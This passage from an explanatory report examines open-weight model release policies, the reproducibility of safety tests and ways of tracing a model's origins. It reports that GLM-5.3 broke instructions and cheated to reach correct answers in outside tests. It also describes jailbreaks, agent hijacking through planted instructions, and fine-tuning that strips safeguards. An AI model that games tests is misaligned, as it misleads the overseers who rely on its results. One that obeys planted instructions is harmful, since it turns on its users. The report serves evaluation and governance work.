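The policy handles gradual increases better than a pure marginal-risk rule would. An L1 model is by definition weaker than one already available, so it can't raise the highest level of capability available, and an L2 model is also checked against the red lines. 程 reports that DeepSeek also records each release's marginal and cumulative contribution to risk. But the tiers move as closed models improve. Hacking skills that would put a model in L3 today may put it in L2 a year from now, and for L2 the press accounts mention a red-line analysis but no required margin. The tiers also move if a competitor recklessly publishes a model, because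 every weaker model then falls into L1.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may choose to invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. Still, some people who vote on a release work on the product. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that AI companies will always keep voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with their business interests.

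It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), found on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and gave no reason. Readers' saved copies continued to circulate. DeepSeek might have removed the document to correct a typing error or because it had abandoned the policy, and nothing so far indicates which.

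### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is advice for all developers of frontier open-weight models. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people will run the model.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
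- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible, including what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend making one overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately. The same model can therefore be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable elsewhere. This complicates decisions about open weights, because once a developer publishes them, attackers can use them against any country, however poor its cyber defences.

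The framework's main claim is that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than closed ones, so a developer should start to worry at a lower level of ability. Filters, monitoring and bans reduce the risk from a closed model. Publishing the weights removes these controls and exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once, including those who can make it more dangerous by retraining it. A model with a given score before release is therefore more dangerous if its weights will be public.

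Tse and colleagues acknowledge two objections to a lower threshold for open weights. Closed models are less well protected than the comparison suggests, since some providers sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to override safeguards. Open weights also help defenders, which might justify raising the thresholds over time. The case for a lower threshold still holds, because a provider can close a fine-tuning service but can't recall weights. However, the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers could accept the principle and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

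The developer places the model in one of three zones based on an overall judgement. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions with their safeguards removed, and the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are published, the only measures left are in the wider ecosystem, such as patching software or asking hubs to remove copies.

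Open-weight models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone. A company can manage this level of risk indefinitely in a closed model, but most of the precautions for an open-weight model end when its weights are published. Developers can reasonably use the zone to wait while defences or evidence improve, but not as a permanent category for published weights.

The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. DeepSeek includes it, which seems the safer choice because nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model that misbehaves, although this argument concerns only what could happen.

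### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines set out a proposal for staged release on 31 July 2026, after publishing the weights of both Inkling models. Each stage has its own purpose:

- Trusted defenders use the model first through a monitored endpoint, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the provider's servers to build protective tools. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
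- Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals, to learn how its safeguards fail and what it can do at worst.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model before the controls come off.
- The developer publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

Hosted fine-tuning, the unusual stage, lets customers change the model with their own data, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access. Thinking Machines considers it riskier than ordinary hosted access but less risky than open weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this stage.

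Thinking Machines stresses that the stages don't have to end with published weights, and that a model it holds back now could become safe enough to release as defences improve. The stages also have to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model that newer ones have overtaken. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop the process, but it plans to publish those criteria later. Without them, a staged release may be no more careful than a slow product launch.

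Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August 2026 but holding back the weights. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights.

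Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) worked with several Chinese security firms and Tsinghua and Nankai universities to test the model on real software. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high severity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Staged release is supposed to give defenders this kind of head start.

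Accounts differ on who else had access in those first days. A WIRED story, which ChinaTechNews reposted on 18 August as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), describes a limited release to trusted partners. But ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) had already reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model. Tse and colleagues write that vetted partners got access first and broader access followed. If paying subscribers got access within a day of the announcement, the broader release began almost immediately.

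Z.ai missed its announced release date for the weights and put them on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. According to the model card, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests turning browser flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April. The two scores come from different testers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a similar level of skill went from restricted access to public download in under five months.

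Two weeks is a short time to repair more than a thousand serious flaws, and companies that install updates slowly would have gained little from the delay. The delay also couldn't preserve every safeguard. According to ChinaTechNews, Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The weights carry the effects of that training but don't include the screening and monitoring systems.

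### After a worrying result

A developer concerned by a model's test results can offer the model only through a hosted endpoint, delay releasing the weights, or try to make the model less dangerous. Guancha (观察者网) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights.

Removing particular knowledge from a trained model is difficult. "Unlearning" methods attempt this through further training, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that these methods hide the knowledge more than they remove it. Attackers have broken the best of them by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Some researchers instead try to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model during training, so developers can leave those parts out of the public version. This has worked only at small scale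 so far.

Filtering the training data has stronger evidence behind it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. UK AISI's figure of a more than tenfold advantage over defences added after training comes from this study.

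GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as those models. A much more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, and anyone can give a filtered model the missing documents. Researchers also don't know which texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines points out that much biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns these from particular documents. Hacking overlaps far more with ordinary programming, because a model that can repair code has also learned how it breaks. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai's model card describes GLM-5.3's hacking skills as emergent and faster to develop than expected. It's hard to see which documents Z.ai could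 have removed to prevent that without making the model worse at coding.

Timing also limits data filtering, because developers filter data before training but get worrying test results afterwards. Applying a filter then means retraining the model from scratch, which few companies will do after just spending so much money on it, so in practice filtering is more useful for the next model.

### Could an outsider tell whether the developer followed the rules?

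| Rule | What an outsider can check | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: choose the most open option the evidence supports | Scores of the published model against other open-weight models | How it weighs the evidence; it has not yet set criteria |
| DeepSeek: three tiers and red lines | Whether the model card contains the promised statement; roughly which tier a published model belongs in | The committee's decision and the safety margin |
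| Concordia AI and Z.ai: three zones | Whether access widened in stages | The overall judgement that put a model in a zone |
| Z.ai's staging of GLM-5.3 | The dates, and the scores in the model card | What had to improve before the weights came out |

DeepSeek's rules come closest to being checkable by outsiders. According to 程, DeepSeek must confirm in each model card that it carried out the assessment, name the risk areas, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. Anyone with the weights can also test the model against its competitors to estimate its tier. But the press accounts don't name the reference models or the tests that decide the tier, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits.

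GLM-5.3's tier on DeepSeek's scale for cyberattacks would depend on which test is used. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds software flaws, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8%. That would put it in L3. But it trailed the best closed models on tests of exploiting flaws, which would make it L2 at most. A company in this position could pick the tier it preferred and defend the choice.

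Outsiders also have the least ability to check release decisions about the most dangerous models. They can confirm an L1 rating by finding a stronger model that is already public. An L3 release depends on the safety margin, and ChinaTechNews reports no commitment to publish the full analysis. OpenAI similarly kept its thresholds for gpt-oss private. When a company withholds a model, outsiders can't check the decision at all because they have no weights to test.

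DeepSeek could fix part of this without revealing anything dangerous by naming the reference models and the tests that will decide the release before it sees the results, much as Zhang proposes for assumptions about attackers. The safety margin is harder to disclose safely, because attackers might learn from a full account where to concentrate their efforts. An independent auditor could review that account in confidence and publish only a verdict.

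## What do developers publish about their tests, and can others repeat them?

Anyone can run an open-weight model, but repeating its developer's safety tests also requires the questions, settings and scoring rules, and developers often publish none of these. Many publish no safety tests suited to open weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that existing evaluation methods were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four practices meant to fill that gap. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

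This fits the finding by Casper and colleagues that hardly any developers report adversarial fine-tuning. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, though, so they aren't independent.

### What model cards leave out

Z.ai, a leading developer, published little about the safety of its GLM-5.2 model. When CAISI assessed the model, it compared its own results with Z.ai's wherever Z.ai had reported any. Z.ai had made claims about coding but had reported no results for hacking ability, refusals, or resistance to agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in an email or document and the model follows them. CAISI therefore had no safety results from Z.ai to check. According to The Next Web, Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model.

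DeepSeek also didn't mention pre-release safety tests in the system card for V3.2, which it released in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The article's author, Shakeel Hashim, thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. If DeepSeek keeps to its December 2026 risk policy, readers of its model cards will learn whether it tested a model, but they won't be able to repeat the tests from a summary.

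Missing details also slow research on safeguards. For example, researchers would like to know why filtering the training data worked better in some experiments than it did for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues point out that model cards often don't report how much data the developer removed or how much computing power the filtering used, so nobody can compare the attempts precisely.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card. The developer would record the size of each test set, the date of the test, and whether people or a language model, and which one, graded the answers. The developer would also record how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and whether anyone had repeated the tests after later changes, such as training on another model's answers. These entries would help a company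 that builds on the model judge whether the results still apply to its version. However, the card's section for benchmark results is optional.

### What another laboratory needs

A laboratory that wants to repeat a safety test needs nine things from whoever ran it.

| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint and its hash | An earlier or compressed copy may refuse more or less often |
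| The prompts | Rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer |
| The system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) | Telling a model that it assists security professionals can make it more willing to write attack code |
| The sampling settings | More randomness makes rare answers more common |
| The tools | A model that can run code can test and repair an attack instead of only describing it |
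| The number of attempts | Rare failures have more chances to appear |
| The scoring rules | Counting every partial answer as a violation gives a higher rate than counting only usable ones |
| The grader | Two people or models can apply the same rules differently |
| The raw results | Others can recount them and look for mistakes |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, so two laboratories with matching hashes can be confident that they have the same file. Showing who made the file requires a signature. The same file can still behave differently in two laboratories if they run it with different software or settings.

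CAISI had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2, a full one and a compressed one that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. It used the compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that one to its own customers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results, especially for safeguards.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect test scores as much as the choice of model. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. On one of these tests, the five models CAISI compared all scored between 97.1% and 100%, so a laboratory that used a different prompt could easily have ranked them in a different order.

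Safety test scores can depend on the format of the questions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools) makes six models less safe. Three of the author's five predictions about the direction of the effects were wrong. The author noticed the effect of question format only while exploring the data, so they ran a second experiment with its analysis fixed in advance. It included 18 tests that could have refuted the finding, and none did. One of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to build the test software, but the conclusions hold when its results are excluded. The code, data and advance plans are public, so others can check the work without asking the author for anything.

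Sampling settings can hide a violation completely. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time, and that the opening determines the rest of the answer. At 0.5, the model complies in only 1.2% of attempts, and at 1.5 it complies in 19%. At zero it never complies, because the program always picks the most likely token. A tester who used a temperature of zero could run this prompt thousands of times and truthfully report no violations, even though anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can choose any temperature.

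Scoring requires deciding what counts as a violation and who applies the rule. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the approach used by the data company Scale AI. Graders first rate how harmful the request is without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. For example, providing working code for a scanner that looks for weaknesses is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own software, and a critical one if the user named a victim.

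As well as checking whether a model complied, CAISI counted the relevant details in each answer. Under the most effective public jailbreak, GLM-5.2's answers to malicious hacking requests tended to become less detailed, which checking compliance alone would not have shown.

Language models now do much of this grading because human graders are slow and expensive. These models can favour answers similar to their own. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that such grading adds uncertainty unless someone checks it against human judgement or the task itself. If a developer names the grading model and publishes its instructions, others can regrade the same answers. Without these details, a change of grader could be mistaken for a change in the tested model's safety.

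Raw results can show that a score is misleading even when it was calculated correctly. Irregular, an AI security research company, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke instructions in some of the tests. A reader who saw only the number of correct answers would take them as evidence of skill. With logs of each step the model took, another laboratory can separate the answers the model worked out from those it got by cheating.

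### How much "no violations found" proves

A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test may still comply with others. Suppose the requests are independent and the model complies with 1% of such requests. The chance that it refuses all 300 is then 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out compliance rates above about 1% but can't rule out lower ones.

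The highest rate still compatible with *n* clean attempts is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Attempts without a violation | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A report of "no violations found" that omits the number of attempts could match any row of this table. The difference matters because an attacker needs only one success. If a model complies 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. Nobody counts the attempts when someone runs the model on their own computer.

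The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. A tester who sends 30 prompts ten times each has made 300 attempts, but if the model always treats the same prompt the same way, they count as only 30 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. A clean result is also weak evidence about other kinds of prompt, because a model that refuses 3,000 plainly worded requests may still comply every time someone uses a new jailbreak.

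CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 show the difference between a fixed list of attacks and an attacker who adapts. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks, selected the best one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. It then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models did, but for fewer than the closed American models. CAISI ran this system five times per model and reported the spread between runs, but it tested only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

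The number of attempts matters just as much when the testers are looking for successes. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, more than any openly available model the company had tested before. A model with a 10% chance of completing a scenario on each try will probably fail a single try, but has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. A defender who knows that a model succeeded at least once knows the attack is possible, but also needs the number of tries to estimate how often it would work.

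Reporting this uncertainty is still uncommon. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, which also stops them from ending a test as soon as the results look good. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, asks evaluators in its published guidance to state the statistical model behind their analysis. For a safety test, that would include stating whether the result applies only to the prompts tested or to all similar requests people might make.

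### What outsiders found after release

Two outside tests of GLM-5.2's refusals seem to contradict each other. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests.

The kind of request probably explains most of the difference. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose and tried each with and without a jailbreak. It also gave GLM-5.2 ten technical tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks, without any openly malicious framing. The model never refused, even in conversations of up to 300 turns. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26% by the formula above. Still, the result agrees with SaferAI's and suggests that the model reacts mainly to stated bad intentions, which a competent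 attacker would leave out.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that readily gave detailed but incorrect answers would therefore look dangerous on this test.

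Refusals can also distort a test of ability. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Most outside testers, unlike CAISI, can't get closed models with the outer safeguards switched off, so their comparisons may understate what closed models can do.

Scale AI ran a much larger test of refusals in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 hacking requests covering eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to comply, and Scale sent them to six models. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it served an offensive purpose and was specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues report that the worst model, which was open-weight, gave violating answers to 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

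With so many prompts, chance can't explain a gap of that size. If the prompts were a random sample of possible requests, the margin of error on the 44% would be about two percentage points. The choice of prompts and grader is a larger source of doubt, and other laboratories would need the same prompts and grader to repeat the test. The 44% is also the result for the worst of the six models, so it doesn't represent open-weight models in general. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in results that make the problem look serious.

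Each of the 1,849 requests was a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs. The 44% figure includes neither kind of test, so it may understate how much help a patient attacker could get.

Several organisations also tested GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and GLM-5.3 is the latest model in NIST's list of CAISI evaluations. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their own tests on 29 September. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time,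 while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a comparison in which its own product is unbeaten deserves some suspicion. Other laboratories can check the GLM-5.3 result by downloading the same weights and trying similar techniques. The Claude result is harder to repeat because Anthropic can change its filters at any time. How much that result of zero proves also depends on the number of attempts.

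Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, published another test on 30 October. The institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores had also more than doubled. Anthropic, Z.ai and the institute all found GLM-5.3 good at hacking. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their tests, because Anthropic and Z.ai have opposite commercial interests and the institute sells no competing model.

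All these tests of GLM-5.3 were published after the weights, so they could help defenders but could no longer change the decision to release them. Moonshot AI, by contrast, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates. A staged release makes it possible to publish test results before the weights, but a few days allow little more than a preliminary test.

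Outside tests are easier to compare when one organisation puts many models through the same scenarios. A public tracker launched in December 2026 does this for models working as autonomous agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that the models differed widely in safety and that open-weight models did worst.

### Would full disclosure help attackers?

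Developers have reasonable grounds for not publishing everything. A list of prompts that got past a model's safeguards is also a list of working jailbreaks, and the answers may contain dangerous instructions. The data for adversarial fine-tuning would save an attacker even more work. Publishing test questions also makes them unreliable for later tests, because they end up in training data and future models may do well simply from having been trained on them.

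The objection applies to only part of what a laboratory needs to repeat a test. An attacker learns almost nothing from a checkpoint's hash, the temperature, the number of attempts or the name of the grading model. Developers could publish these for every test, along with a few harmless sample prompts. CAISI, for example, described the size and purpose of its private test sets without printing the questions. Such a summary lets readers judge how strong the evidence is, but they must still trust the tester to report it honestly.

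Auditors can check more if they see the sensitive material in confidence. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight models need full access to the weights and to the model's internal states, since tampering changes the model itself. Any auditor has that access once the weights are public, but still lacks the developer's prompts, harmful answers and fine-tuning data. When auditors see this material in confidence, the public has to trust them, and their independence matters more if the developer chooses them and sets the terms. Transformer reports that METR, RAND, the research group Transluce and others have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, sets a minimum level of independence, access and transparency for evaluations.

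A third option is to publish a hash, which works for prompts as well as for weights. Before testing, the evaluator puts the questions, scoring rules and planned number of attempts in one file and publishes only the file's hash, so the questions stay secret during the test. Later, the evaluator shows the file to an auditor, or to everyone once the questions are no longer dangerous. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the evaluator didn't change the questions or rules after seeing the results. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file and use the hash to confirm the guess.

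This procedure can't show that the questions were good. An evaluator could also cheat by publishing hashes for ten test sets and later revealing only the one with the most flattering result. To prevent this, evaluators would have to announce how many sets they plan to use and report the results for all of them.

Held-back tests work particularly well with open-weight models. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, where someone could record them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it did not have to send its private questions to Z.ai. It can reuse them on Z.ai's next model with less worry that they have leaked into the training data.

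## How can anyone tell where a model came from?

A bank that downloads a model for its customer-service chatbot might want to check where the model came from. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the developer published. Fingerprints, which are traits of a model that survive modification, can give strong evidence of whether it derives from the earlier model named on its page, especially when the weights are public. Outsiders can rarely confirm the developer's claims about the training data, including whether it contained outputs from another company's model.

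### Checking the file

Matching hashes show that two copies of a file are identical. But if the developer posts the hash on the same page as the model, an intruder who takes over the page can replace both.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to a private key that only the developer holds. The developer also publishes a linked public key. Signing software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The user's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the file or signed it with a different private key. Users still have to be sure that the public key belongs to the developer, so they should get it from somewhere other than the page they are checking.

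A large model usually comes as many files, including the settings and the tokenizer. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a model-signing format in which the developer signs a list of every file's hash. Developers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a free service that links the signature to an account, such as a company email address, and records it in a public log.

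A valid signature is no evidence that a model is safe. Someone who modifies a model so that it no longer refuses requests can sign the result with their own key, and that signature will also be valid. The original signature doesn't cover modified copies. Customers of a hosted endpoint can't check a signature because they don't have the model file.

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software, also have fields for AI models. Between them they cover a model's architecture, datasets, test results, licence and known limitations, as well as the models it derives from. The publisher fills in these fields, so signing the document proves who made the claims but not that they are true.

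For ordinary software, tools can compile much of this list automatically, because programs declare the packages they depend on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Label* that this doesn't work for AI. A model's training datasets appear only in optional tags on Hugging Face, and finding out which models an application uses means searching its code.

### What publishers declare

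Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Each page has a field for the base model, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field is optional and unverified. The paper cites a count by Horwitz and colleagues, who found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the hub. Someone who uploads a renamed copy of another company's model can leave the field blank or name a different parent.

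Large developers don't do much better. Casper and colleagues read the reports for 16 prominent open-weight model families, including six that make images or video. None of the reports mentioned any technique for tracing where a model came from, although a developer could have used one without reporting it.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes a "hidden heritage problem", in which a company that builds on a model can't tell whether the model's way of refusing requests came from its developer or from another model whose answers were in the training data. If researchers later find a flaw in that other model, the company won't know that its own product may have inherited the flaw.

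### How licence terms get lost

Licence information can also get lost when one model is built from another. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that it requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that half of the models derived directly from Gemma had lost their licence information. It examined 908,449 models with declared relatives and flagged about half for mismatched licence labels, many because the information had been lost between parent and child.

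Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Developers kept licences written specifically for machine learning, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence dropped its restrictions. Developers kept permissive licences, which impose few conditions, from dataset to application 95.1% of the time.

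These figures are counts of labels, and a missing label isn't always a breach. An application's licence may cover only its own code, and whether it must also repeat the terms of a model the application calls is a legal question. But if those terms are left out, a customer who reads only the application's licence won't learn that the model's developer has banned the planned use.

Most popular models have no such restrictions in the first place. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only 21.2% had a model card that referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may be unenforceable.

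### Fingerprints in the weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. If the weights of two models match closely, then probably either one derives from the other or both derive from a third.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool, modelDNA, that looks for such matches without downloading the whole model:

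1. It chooses positions to sample in each weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights). The choice depends only on the matrix's size and its place in the model, so models of the same shape get the same positions.
2. It reads about half a million weights from each matrix it samples. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes 100 to 300 MB of data instead of about 15 GB.
3. It compares these samples with stored ones from 37 base models. The most direct measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The tool also compares broader patterns, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer.
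4. It combines the comparisons into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 inconclusive.

In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their origins, modelDNA picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. These samples are small. If the comparisons were independent, the results would still be compatible with a false-match rate of 2.8% and a miss rate of 21%.

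modelDNA could not confirm the parents of two other models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48, because it can't yet align models of different depths. It also gave no verdict on a copy compressed with a method called GPTQ, though it still ranked the true parent first.

Compression is less of a problem if the tool can read the format. A copy of Mistral-7B with most weights stored in about 4 bits had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. At that level of compression, the tool can't distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, but it still identifies the parent.

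The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merged model. Merging usually produces something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the merged model's sample *y* is roughly a weighted average of the parents' samples:

*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ, where the proportions *a* add up to 1.

The tool looks for the proportions of the parent models that fit best. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. If the real parent isn't on it, the tool may give misleading shares to more distant ancestors.

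Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a method that can compare models with different numbers of layers. It relies on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. For each layer, they square the singular values *σ*, add them up and take the square root:

*t* = √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σ*ₙ²)

A model's values of *t* from the first layer to the last form a curve. If one model has fewer layers, the researchers fill in points between its values to make the two curves equally long. They then calculate how closely the curves correlate and average the result over the types of matrix.

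In experiments on more than 110 pairs of models, this score distinguished between pairs trained independently, pairs of different sizes from the same series, and pairs with a shared base. It also still worked after compression, merging and the removal of small weights.

Models with a shared base all score close to 1, so Chen and colleagues added a second measure that compares the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs. On this measure, Llama-3.1-8B's similarity to the original was 0.976 after they fine-tuned it on 10% of a dataset and 0.889 after they used the full dataset. An auditor could use this measure to estimate how heavily someone had retrained a model after copying it.

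### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured the spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which help a model relate the words in a text to one another. The two models' layer-by-layer measurements had a correlation of 0.927. In the group's own comparisons, unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived models above 0.9.

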